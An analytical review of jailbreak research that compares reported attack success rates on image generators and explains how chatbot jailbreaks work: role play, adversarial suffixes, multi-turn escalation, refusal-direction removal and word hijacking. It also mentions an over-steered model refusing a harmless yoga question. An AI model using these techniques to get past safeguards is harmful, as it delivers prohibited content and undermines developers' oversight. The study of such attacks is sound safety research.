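Jin and colleagues count a picture toward the human-verified success rate only if both GPT-4o and the annotators found it harmful. This removes GPT-4o's false alarms but can't add back harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed.

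The paper names nine generators and gives results for seven. The table shows percentages of all prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last column gives the range of success rates across the seven generators.

| Attack | Passed both checkers | Judged harmful (success) | Confirmed by people | Success on all seven generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.75 | 6.75–8.25 |
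| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25–5.25 |
| Perception-guided Jailbreak | 51.75 | 5.75 | 5.50 | 1.75–6.00 |
| DACA | 57.00 | 8.25 | 8.00 | 4.75–8.25 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50–0.75 |

### One row in detail

Perception-guided Jailbreak got 207 of its 400 prompts (51.75%) past both checkers. GPT-4o classified 23 of the resulting pictures as harmful (5.75% of all 400 prompts), and the annotators confirmed 22 of them (5.50%). The other 184 prompts that passed, roughly nine in ten, produced pictures that GPT-4o classified as harmless, so the rewriting seems to have removed the harmful content along with the suspicious words.

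With 400 prompts, a rate of 5.75% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. SneakyPrompt's 7% and DACA's 8.25% are too close to that rate to show which of the three attacks works best on this generator.

For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate and the success rate are identical on all seven generators. Taken literally, this means that 367 pictures passed the image checker and GPT-4o judged all of them harmful. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4o judged only 23 of 207 harmful for Perception-guided Jailbreak. Perhaps the bypass rates for these three attacks count only harmful pictures. Jin and colleagues don't explain why the rates match, so I would compare the attacks by their success rates and ignore the bypass rates for these three.

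A bigger problem is the missing control run with the original prompts. The separate tests of the checkers allow a rough estimate of what it would have shown. GPT-4o-mini missed about 17% of harmful prompts, averaged over these eight categories, and Multihead Detector missed about 46% of harmful pictures. If every prompt that GPT-4o-mini missed had produced a harmful picture, then

0.17 × 0.46 ≈ 0.08,

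so about 8% of the original prompts would have succeeded without any attack. The true figure is probably lower, because a harmful prompt doesn't always produce a harmful picture. But the attacks themselves succeeded only 0.5% to 8.25% of the time, so the results don't show that any of them did better than the original wording.

### Why the original papers report higher rates

Part of the difference arises because Huang and colleagues' 92% is a bypass rate, which should be compared with the benchmark's 51.75%, not its 5.75%. The two papers' results are fairly close where they measure similar things. In Huang and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o missed 43.8% of rewritten prompts, not far from the share that passed GPT-4o-mini and the image checker in the benchmark.

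The checkers affect the success rate just as much. Huang and colleagues also tried all five attacks on SDXL, an open model, and each scored 100%, including Ring-A-Bell, which scored only 14% on DALL·E 3. This suggests that their copy of SDXL had no working prompt checker. In the benchmark, which put two checkers around an early version of SDXL, the same attacks succeeded between 0.75% and 6.75% of the time.

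SneakyPrompt's original results came from a program that could reword its prompts in response to the filter. In the benchmark, the attack's success rate hardly changed from one generator to the next, which suggests that Jin and colleagues prepared the prompts once and reused them. A search with feedback from GPT-4o-mini would probably have done better, so the 7% success rate is probably lower than what a persistent attacker could achieve.

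Ring-A-Bell is at a particular disadvantage because none of the generators in the benchmark had undergone the concept removal it is designed to defeat. A language model can also easily spot the odd or explicit words in its prompts. The 0.5% success rate therefore measures how poorly these prompts get past GPT-4o-mini, not how reliable concept removal is.

The prompts also differed. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 prompts for each of five types of harmful content. Jin and colleagues collected many of theirs from real users of image generators and from sites such as Reddit and 4chan.

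### A comparison with much higher rates

*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* compares a new search method, called CRACK, with the same five attacks and one other. Its main results cover Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E 3. Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker was always on, and each test added one other filter. DALL·E 3 ran with its own undisclosed safeguards. An attack succeeded if it got past every filter and a classifier flagged the picture as unsafe. The classifier was either Q16, which covers many kinds of unsafe content, or NudeNet, which detects only nudity.

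The table gives success rates in per cent for prompts from I2P, as judged by Q16. The first five columns of figures show the filter that the test added to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | Word list | Text classifier | Image classifier | Classifier on CLIP image embeddings | Text-and-image classifier | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 52 | 61 | 92 | 80 | 47 | 26 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 63 | 61 | 70 | 60 | 12 | 21 |
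| Perception-guided Jailbreak | 46 | 44 | 66 | 67 | 25 | 22 |
| DACA | 16 | 4 | 35 | 26 | 30 | 15 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 12 | 5 | 55 | 16 | 34 | 13 |
| CRACK | 99 | 90 | 95 | 89 | 83 | 44 |

The text and the table sometimes give different figures for CRACK, such as 66.35% and 76.35% for the same test. Some rates for the NSFW-200 set, such as 33.63%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 200, so they may be averages over several runs.

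Most of these results don't contradict the benchmark, because they come from tests that measured something different. The tests against the two image filters, for example, used no prompt checker, whereas every prompt in the benchmark had to get past GPT-4o-mini first.

The number of tries probably matters as well. SneakyPrompt needed an average of up to 40 queries per prompt in this comparison. Perception-guided Jailbreak doesn't search, so one might expect it to get a single try, but its results suggest otherwise. Against the image classifier, it succeeded with 66% of the prompts. When the experimenters submitted the successful prompts again, only 26% worked. Let q be a prompt's chance of success with one picture. If the first round had allowed one picture per prompt, the expected success rate on re-use would be

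mean(q²) / mean(q) ≥ mean(q),

because the first round favours prompts with a high q. The second rate should therefore have been at least about 66%. Unless the conditions changed between the rounds, each prompt must have had more than one chance in the first.

The same paper also reports how many of 10,000 random paraphrases of sexual prompts passed the filters and still produced a picture close enough to the intended meaning. The share was 12.3% with a text filter alone and 2.7% with both a text filter and an image filter. The lower figure is closer to the benchmark's results than to anything in CRACK's row. But if each paraphrase had an independent 2.7% chance of success, trying 40 would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time.

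The results for MMA-Diffusion are harder to reconcile. In the table, it succeeded 61% of the time against the text classifier, but when Jin and colleagues tested what appears to be the same classifier on ready-made MMA-Diffusion prompts, it caught 98% of them. A few extra queries would not normally raise the pass rate from 2% to 61%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that MMA-Diffusion did worse than four other attacks against this classifier, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the 2026 table, it instead ranks level with SneakyPrompt and well above DACA and Perception-guided Jailbreak.

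### What the filters let through without an attack

The September 2026 comparison has no control in its main table either. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues help fill this gap by running unaltered harmful prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several filters. Their 6,432 prompts cover 14 categories, and they kept only those that had produced the intended harmful content on at least one of two newer generators. They made two images from each prompt and counted a success if either was harmful.

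| Filter | Success without an attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Image classifier on CLIP embeddings | 66 |
| Q16, used as a filter | 51 |
| Text classifier | 17 |
| Word list | 12 |
| All four together | 9 |

The CLIP-based image classifier and the text classifier are the same programs as in the CRACK comparison. Against the image classifier, plain prompts succeeded 66% of the time in one study, and Perception-guided Jailbreak's prompts succeeded 67% of the time in the other, so the attack may have added little or nothing. Against the text classifier, prompts succeeded 44% of the time with the attack and 17% without it, so the rewording probably helped.

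These comparisons are only rough. Zhang and colleagues selected prompts that work, used a different judge and did not run Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, so a true control for the CRACK comparison would probably be lower. The 12% for the word list also makes that filter look better than it is, because they drew its words from the prompts they then tested it on.

### What the I2P prompts contain

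Many papers report success rates on I2P, which comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* and contains 4,703 prompts in seven categories. *Ethical-Lens* (2024) says the collectors found them by searching for keywords on Lexica, a website for sharing Stable Diffusion prompts. A keyword search also returns prompts that use the word harmlessly, which probably explains many of I2P's wrong labels.

Jin and colleagues' annotators found 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant and classed another 35.1% as copyright problems, a category that I2P doesn't have. That leaves under 29% with any other kind of harmful content. The share of sexual prompts fell from 17.7% to 2.6%.

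I2P is still useful for its original purpose. *Safe Latent Diffusion* set out to measure how often a generator produces inappropriate pictures from the kinds of prompts people really write, and those include harmless-sounding prompts that produce disturbing pictures. A test of jailbreaks, however, needs prompts that the safeguards ought to block.

Other prompts in the set have the opposite problem, because they name the prohibited content outright. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that Midjourney's prompt filter would have blocked 34% of I2P. It also identified about 1,100 prompts that passed the filter and were likely to produce inappropriate pictures on Stable Diffusion at least half the time. Without a control, a test that includes those prompts will overstate the attack's success rate, because it will count successes that needed no rewording.

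Papers that report results on I2P also use different selections of its prompts, so two of them can have few prompts in common. Hsu and colleagues used a few hundred of the prompts, while Xiong and colleagues used them all. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used 220 prompts from a subset that earlier researchers had assembled from cases where a picture was already flagged as unsafe.

### Classifiers as judges

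Much of this research uses Q16 to judge whether an attack succeeded, but Q16 makes a lot of mistakes. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it flagged 41% of harmful pictures and 6.35% of harmless ones. If an attack produced 1,000 pictures, 100 of them harmful, Q16 would flag about 41 of the harmful pictures and 57 of the harmless ones. The reported success rate would be 9.8%, close to the true rate of 10%, even though more than half of the flagged pictures would be harmless.

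If 600 of the 1,000 pictures were harmful, Q16 would flag about 246 of them and 25 harmless ones, so the reported success rate would be 27% instead of the true 60%. If none were harmful, the reported rate would still be about 6%. The classifier therefore overstates low success rates and understates high ones.

With these error rates, testing one picture per prompt could not produce a reported success rate much above 41%. CRACK's 99% must therefore come from several tries per prompt or from pictures that Q16 recognises unusually well, and both are plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that Q16 recognised 48% of harmful pictures overall, but 95% of terrifying ones and only 11% of explicit pornography. An attack can therefore score higher because its prompts concern horror.

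GPT-4o seems to be a better judge. The annotators in the benchmark agreed with nearly all of its "harmful" verdicts, and in the separate test it recognised 86% of harmful pictures. If it missed the same share in the attack test, the true success rate for Perception-guided Jailbreak on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be closer to 6.5% than to 5.75%. Zhang and colleagues instead gave a small multimodal model a description of what to look for in each picture, based on notes people had written about its prompt. This model recognised about 92% of the harmful pictures, but the approach only works for prompts that already have such notes.

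### Old and new generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, remains a popular target because researchers can run it on their own computers with any filter they choose. Results on it are weak evidence of how well an attack works on a commercial service. In the CRACK comparison, SneakyPrompt succeeded with 47% to 92% of I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the filter, and with 26% on DALL·E 3. Only 11% of its successful DALL·E 3 prompts worked a second time.

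A generator's age seems to matter less than its safeguards. In tests by Jin and colleagues, four of the five attacks had lower bypass rates on SDXL than on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, although they say that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL tend to be more vulnerable than newer models such as this one. Without filters, newer generators can produce harmful pictures more often. Zhang and colleagues got harmful pictures from 79% of their prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 92% on Stable Diffusion 3, probably because newer models follow instructions better. The rate for Stable Diffusion 3 is somewhat inflated because it was one of the two models they had used to select the prompts, but HiDream, a newer model they had not used for this, still reached 90%.

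*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested more recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and did include a control. Unlike in the other tests in this section, the attacker wanted the picture to contain harmful written text. On one set of prompts, plain requests succeeded 24% to 34% of the time across seven generators, compared with 28% to 38% for SneakyPrompt and 26% to 40% for DACA. Neither attack beat the plain requests by more than 6 percentage points on any one generator. All of these rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a set of 50 prompts, so a 6-point gain would mean only three more successes.

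## How jailbreaks of language models differ

Several of the attacks and checkers in these tests are language models, which can also be jailbroken. Research on attacking image generators grew out of earlier work on jailbreaking language models, as Liu and colleagues note, and the two fields share much of their vocabulary. An attacker targeting a filtered image generator mostly has to get text past a separate program, whereas a chatbot's main safeguard is part of the network that writes the answers, so the attacker has to change how that network responds.

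### Refusal as a trained response

A chatbot is usually a decoder-only language model, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is finished. The starting text includes the user's message, the operator's instructions (the system prompt) and markers that show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins.

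A language model first learns from huge amounts of ordinary text, including material the developer would rather it not repeat. In later refusal training, developers use human preferences and feedback from other AI systems to adjust the model's weights until a refusal is the most likely answer to certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to such a request by submitting a modified version of it.

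Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot not to discuss cats. A question about cats still reaches the network in full, and the weights still contain what the model learned about them. The only protection is that the model is now much more likely to refuse than to answer.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it. If a compliant answer would open with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, the probability of the opening is 0.0081, and it is this low almost entirely because of the first token. Once the model has produced that token, the rest of the answer is likely to follow. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a one-letter answer, as in a multiple-choice test, suppresses refusal, possibly because such an answer is too short to include an apology.

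### The main kinds of attack

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train the model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In role play, for example, the user asks for an answer in the voice of a character who has no restrictions. Other prompts set rules for the form of the answer that make a refusal hard to write.

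They tested whether the content of these instructions mattered. One prompt told GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the harmful answers stopped. Another prompt told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of refusals, and reversing its rules also stopped the harmful answers.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its refusal training. It may therefore be able to answer a request written in code, in another language or in roundabout words without having learned to refuse it in that form. Replacing a sensitive word with a synonym exploits this weakness.

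Wei and colleagues' attacks succeeded on more than 96% of their test prompts against the leading models of early 2023. Most of those prompts came from a set of 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer in their original wording, which gives the test the control that most of the image studies lack. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the two categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses them to test whether techniques that fail individually against a model can succeed in combination.

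Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced human ingenuity with a search program. Their program leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, at the end. It looks for the suffix that minimises

L(x) = −log p(x* | x),

where x is the prompt with the suffix and x* is an opening that agrees to the request. For the cat question above, the loss without a suffix is −log 0.0081, or about 4.8. A suffix that raised the first probability from 0.01 to 0.6 would bring the loss down to about 0.7. The target opening repeats the request, because a suffix that only made the word "sure" likely might do so by changing the subject.

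The program obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes prepared on open models transferred unevenly to commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT.

Other attacks rely on long conversations or prompts. Kumari's *Explained* describes conversations that start with harmless questions and gradually approach the restricted topic, as well as prompts that contain invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. The model continues from all the preceding text, so earlier compliant answers can make another one more likely.

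Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 commercial models. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent with single prompts to nearly 25% in multi-turn conversations, and on Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. For Anthropic's Claude models, the rate rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, but turning on its reasoning mode roughly halved it.

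Conversations were, however, less effective than single prompts against all three of Amazon's Nova models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational success rate of any model, about 8%. Cisco, which also sells security products, reports nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in just over 1,400 conversations, or about five per conversation, so its success rates may not be shares of conversations.

### How well current models hold up

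The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested, but that the effort required varied widely. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes what is probably the same comparison as an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

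Resistance to jailbreaks still varies widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of more than $14,000.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The testers ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. On Grok 4.5, the random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the guided ones produced 385. If each attack was counted only once, the success rates were 6% and 77%.

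All of the techniques were already public, so the result for the two stronger models doesn't rule out that new techniques would work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute had announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Refusal as a direction

Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations just after the user's request in 13 open chat models. They averaged them over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted:

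r = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests.

This is the same kind of calculation that produces a concept direction in a text encoder. They made one such vector for each combination of layer and token position they considered and, for each model, kept the one that best controlled refusal.

To test what the direction does, they removed it from every activation x during a run:

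x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With two invented numbers per activation, suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5). The dot product is 7, so x′ = (5, 5) − 7 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector is at right angles to r̂ and has nothing left along that direction. With this change, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect and made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

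Arditi and colleagues also examined why an adversarial suffix can work. They tested one suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. The model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the requests had no suffix or a random one, but looked much like those for harmless requests when the adversarial suffix was added. The suffix also affected some of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Heads that normally contribute heavily to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This may explain how that suffix works, but the result may not generalise because it comes from one suffix on one model.

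Anyone who has a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction, so refusal training gives open models little protection. Removing it didn't always stop all refusals, though. After the removal, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 23% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 63% and 4%. The system prompt made much less difference for Qwen models. Llama 2 apparently had some way of refusing that did not depend on this one direction.

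Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

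A shared component could explain both results. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding either one to the model's activations increases the first number by the same amount. If that number controls whether the model refuses, the other two can affect how it refuses. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the activations down into smaller features: a core common to all kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each kind. But with the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had declined for other reasons.

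It is also unclear whether the original direction represents refusal or harmfulness, since Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later evidence that the two are separate. After a jailbreak suppresses the refusal, the activations may still represent the request as harmful.

### Comparing the two systems part by part

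The table compares a typical chatbot with an image generator that has a CLIP text encoder and separate filters.

| | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| What processes the prompt | the model that also writes the answer | a prompt checker and, separately, a text encoder |
| Where the safeguard sits | in the model's weights, sometimes with checkers around it | mostly in checkers before and after the generator, sometimes in its weights |
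| What the attack optimises | the probability of a compliant answer | passing the checkers while keeping the blocked meaning |
| Output | text, one token at a time | a picture, refined from noise over many steps |
| What counts as success | an on-topic answer instead of a refusal | a delivered picture with the prohibited content |
| Role of chance | which of the likely tokens the system picks | the starting noise |
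| Number of turns | one or many | usually one, or several if the service edits pictures |

Concept removal is the closest counterpart to refusal training, because both change the generator. But refusal training teaches a model to refuse and leaves its knowledge in place, while concept removal is meant to stop the model from drawing the concept at all.

A chatbot also takes each token it writes as input for the next one, so an attack that elicits a compliant opening affects the rest of the response. A diffusion model's denoiser receives the same text embedding at every step and has no option to write a refusal. An attack can still influence the image through the embedding, but there is no opening text to target.

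Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is difficult in both fields. Early work on suffix attacks counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the stock phrases on a list. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". Such a test would score a detailed answer that opened with "Hello!" as a refusal, and would score nonsense as a success. Arditi and colleagues therefore used a second score, in which another model judged whether the answer was harmful.

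Wei and colleagues sorted chatbot answers into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. If a user asks about cats and the chatbot describes the musical *Cats*, the answer counts as unclear. Similarly, a prompt can pass an image filter but produce an unrelated image, such as a teapot.

But an on-topic answer can also be wrong, and dangerous instructions are most useful to an attacker if they work. A prohibited picture of a real person does harm even if it is inaccurate. Wei and colleagues did not score accuracy, and the AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance alone may not indicate risk, because its answer may be wrong.

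The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gained, range of uses, ease of use and ease of discovery. The capability score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools can't rate highly. The scale would need a different main criterion for jailbreaks of image models.

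Chance enters a chatbot's answer when the system chooses among likely tokens. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much variety it allows: the system divides the model's scores by T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a refusal scores one point higher than a compliant opening, and no other opening is possible. The chance of a refusal is then

1 / (1 + exp(−1/T)),

which is 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and almost 100% as T approaches 0. At T = 1, ten independent attempts would produce at least one compliant opening about 96% of the time. Wei and colleagues mainly tested at temperature 0, to remove this noise, and found that their best attacks still worked at temperature 1. A tester can likewise fix the seed of an image generator.

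### One request in both systems

Suppose the chatbot that avoids cats has no other safeguards, and an image service blocks "cat" with a word list and checks finished pictures for cats. The table shows how several jailbreak approaches would probably turn out, based on how the two systems work.

| What the user tries | Chatbot trained not to discuss cats | Image generator with a cat filter |
|---|---|---|
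| a plain request | refuses | the word list blocks it |
| a plain request plus an order to ignore the rules | may comply, though a recent model probably refuses | the word list still finds "cat" and blocks it |
| a plain request plus a suffix optimised for the chatbot | may begin a compliant answer | the word list still finds "cat" and blocks it |
| an invented string that CLIP places near "cat" | probably asks what the word means | passes the word list, and the generator may draw a cat |
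| a slow approach over several messages | may drift into discussing cats | no effect if each request starts afresh |

Even after the invented string passes the word list, the image checker may still detect the cat. The chatbot in this example has no second check, so if it complies with the request, its answer goes straight to the user.

In the second and third rows, the attacker leaves the word "cat" in the prompt, although the word list would block any prompt containing it. The chatbot has to recognise the topic to answer, and the attack targets what happens after that.

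### Why attacks need tailoring

The case for treating these as separate problems rests on four claims:

1. Chatbot jailbreaks mostly work by making a compliant answer more likely than a refusal.
2. A CLIP-based image generator writes no answer, and CLIP does not carry out instructions.
3. Word lists and ordinary classifiers don't carry out instructions either.
4. A substitute works because a particular text encoder places it near the blocked word, which a language model need not do.

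If the first three are true, an attacker can't expect a chatbot jailbreak to work on the image generator. The fourth explains why an image substitute may be useless against a chatbot.

CLIP does not follow instructions because it was trained to match captions with pictures, a task that does not reward doing what a caption commands. It therefore encodes "ignore your rules" as more description. The generator might add a notice board with rules on it, or nothing recognisable.

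Extra words can still help an attacker. The researchers who worked out how Stable Diffusion's original checker operates also got pictures past it by surrounding a request with unrelated details. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach worked about 24% of the time. An order to ignore the rules might have a similar effect, but it would work by diluting the request, as any unrelated sentence could, rather than by being followed as an instruction.

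Under the third claim, an attacker can still fool a classifier, but only by finding text that it allows, because arguments and commands have no special effect on it.

As for the fourth claim, a language model normally has a different vocabulary and different training data from CLIP, so an invented string that CLIP places near "cat" may have no association with cats in the language model. Even Yang and colleagues assumed only that strings would transfer between different CLIP models.

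This is weaker for strings built from recognisable pieces of words, which a language model may also be able to interpret, and it fails for ordinary paraphrases. "Small domestic animals that purr" means much the same to a chatbot as to CLIP, but the chatbot may also have learned to refuse it, so the paraphrase helps an attacker only if refusal training did not cover that wording.

### Where the two fields overlap

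Tailoring an attack to language models or to text-to-image models may take little change in practice, because attacks on both search through tokens in similar ways. Zou and colleagues' program tries different tokens and keeps the replacement with the lowest loss. Programs that attack text encoders also change tokens to improve a score, often the cosine similarity to a target vector. Someone who has one program could build the other by replacing the score.

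Liu and colleagues write both kinds of attack as a single problem, which is to find an input x that maximises the harmfulness of the output while keeping the apparent harmfulness of x itself below a threshold ε:

maximise harm(M(x)) subject to tox(x) < ε.

The formula covers both fields because it leaves the score and the constraint unspecified. Semantic substitution needs the constraint because the blocked word has to disappear from the prompt. Zou and colleagues' suffix attack has no such constraint and leaves the harmful request in the prompt. The objection therefore holds for the search method, but the attacker still needs a different score, a different constraint and access to a different model to calculate them. A string found for one system is still unlikely to work on the other.

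Word substitution is also used against language models, in a more flexible form than swapping in synonyms. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) showed in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that the context of a prompt can give a harmless word a prohibited meaning, which some models then act on without refusing. The type of word made little difference, with the attack's average score staying between 52% and 56% for nouns, pronouns, adjectives and verbs. Substitutes in image prompts, by contrast, usually depend on what the encoder or the viewer already associates with them. CLIP's limit of 76 tokens also leaves little room to redefine a word.

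The best-known result, 74% on Llama 3.3 70B, is an average score, not the share of prompts that succeeded. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, with 0 for a refusal.

Yona and colleagues traced the word's meaning through the 32 layers of a smaller Llama model. Its activations decoded as the ordinary word in the early layers and as the prohibited word in the later ones. Refusal was easiest to control at layer 12, where the ordinary meaning still dominated. They suggest that the model's refusal mechanism may act before the new meaning has formed, and compare this to a security bug in which a program checks a value that then changes before the program uses it.

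If they are right, the mismatch between an image system's filter and its generator has a counterpart inside a single language model, with early layers acting as the filter and later ones producing the answer. But their averages cover 29 requests that the model failed to refuse. Without the same measurements for requests it refused, it is unclear whether the timing differs between the two groups. If it doesn't, it can't explain why the model failed to refuse. They also suggest that the word may instead carry both meanings at once, with enough of the prohibited one to guide the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. In support, they note that a single example could lead one Gemma model to give harmful answers, while further examples led to more refusals.

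Attackers use gradual escalation against image models as well as chatbots. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) finds obfuscation, misdirection and gradual escalation in attacks on both, carried out in different ways. Some image services let a user edit a picture over several requests, so an attacker can approach prohibited content in steps.

The separation is weakest when the prompt checker is itself a language model. Such a checker can follow instructions, so text that argues with it or gives it a competing task may change its verdict. The third of the four claims is then false, and methods from chatbot research apply directly. Language-model services face the same problem because developers put checkers around chatbots too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built and attacked an open-source chain of such safeguards. The paper mentions that Anthropic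 and OpenAI use similar chains to protect Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

A prompt for an image generator, however, has to both change the checker's verdict and describe the picture, unless the service rewrites it before passing it to CLIP. Otherwise, any text that changed the verdict also becomes part of the picture's description. A long argument for allowing cats would use up many of CLIP's 76 tokens, and the generator might draw something the argument suggests, such as a courtroom.

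## Image generators built around a language model

The image generator in the last comparison used CLIP to encode prompts, and CLIP can neither follow instructions nor refuse them. Many newer generators contain a language model that can do both when run as a chatbot. Whether it can also refuse a request for a picture of a cat depends on its role in the generator, particularly whether it is ever used to generate text.

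### Four ways to add a language model

The table assumes an operator who bans cats. Its last two columns are expectations based on the designs, not test results.

| Design | What interprets the request | Can that part refuse? | A string that only CLIP places near "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP plus T5 (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1) | both encoders, side by side | no, they output only vectors | weaker, because T5 has no reason to link it with cats |
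| Language model as text encoder (Qwen-Image) | the language model | no, the system takes its activations before it writes | probably useless |
| Language model that rewrites the prompt (DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT) | the chat model, then the generator's own encoder | yes, the chat model can decline to pass the request on | probably lost, unless the chat model copies it |
| One network for text and pictures (GPT-4o image generation, Emu3, Chameleon) | the network that draws | yes, if it can choose between text and a picture | probably useless |

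Stable Diffusion 3 runs each prompt through two CLIP encoders and T5, a Google language model trained to fill in missing pieces of text. The generator uses only the half of T5 that produces vectors. If CLIP's vectors indicate a cat and T5's indicate nothing in particular, the picture may or may not show a cat. The developers randomly left out encoders during training, so the model also works without T5, and running it that way restores CLIP's full influence. FLUX.1 depends more on T5, which supplies the sequence of vectors, while CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt.

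Alibaba's Qwen-Image encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures. Qwen2.5-VL can refuse requests when used as a chatbot, but in Qwen-Image it only supplies activations to the denoiser. Those activations may well contain something like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, but the denoiser has only learned to turn them into pictures. HiDream similarly adds a Llama chat model to CLIP and T5. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which tested HiDream among other generators, 90% of the harmful prompts produced harmful pictures with no filters in place, so the refusal training of HiDream's Llama encoder evidently gave little protection.

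With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT expands the user's request into a longer description and sends it to the generator through a tool call. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) mentions that some prompts never lead to a tool call. Rewriting can make a disguised request plainer. If the chat model replaces "a small domestic animal that purrs" with "cat", the generator is more likely to draw a cat, but a list of banned words applied after the rewriting step is also more likely to catch the word.

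Liu and colleagues divide systems that produce both text and pictures into two kinds. Some attach a separate diffusion model to a language model, while others, such as Chameleon and Emu3, use a single transformer. Emu3 turns text, images and video into tokens from one shared set and predicts the next token. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive too, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, basing each piece on the earlier ones.

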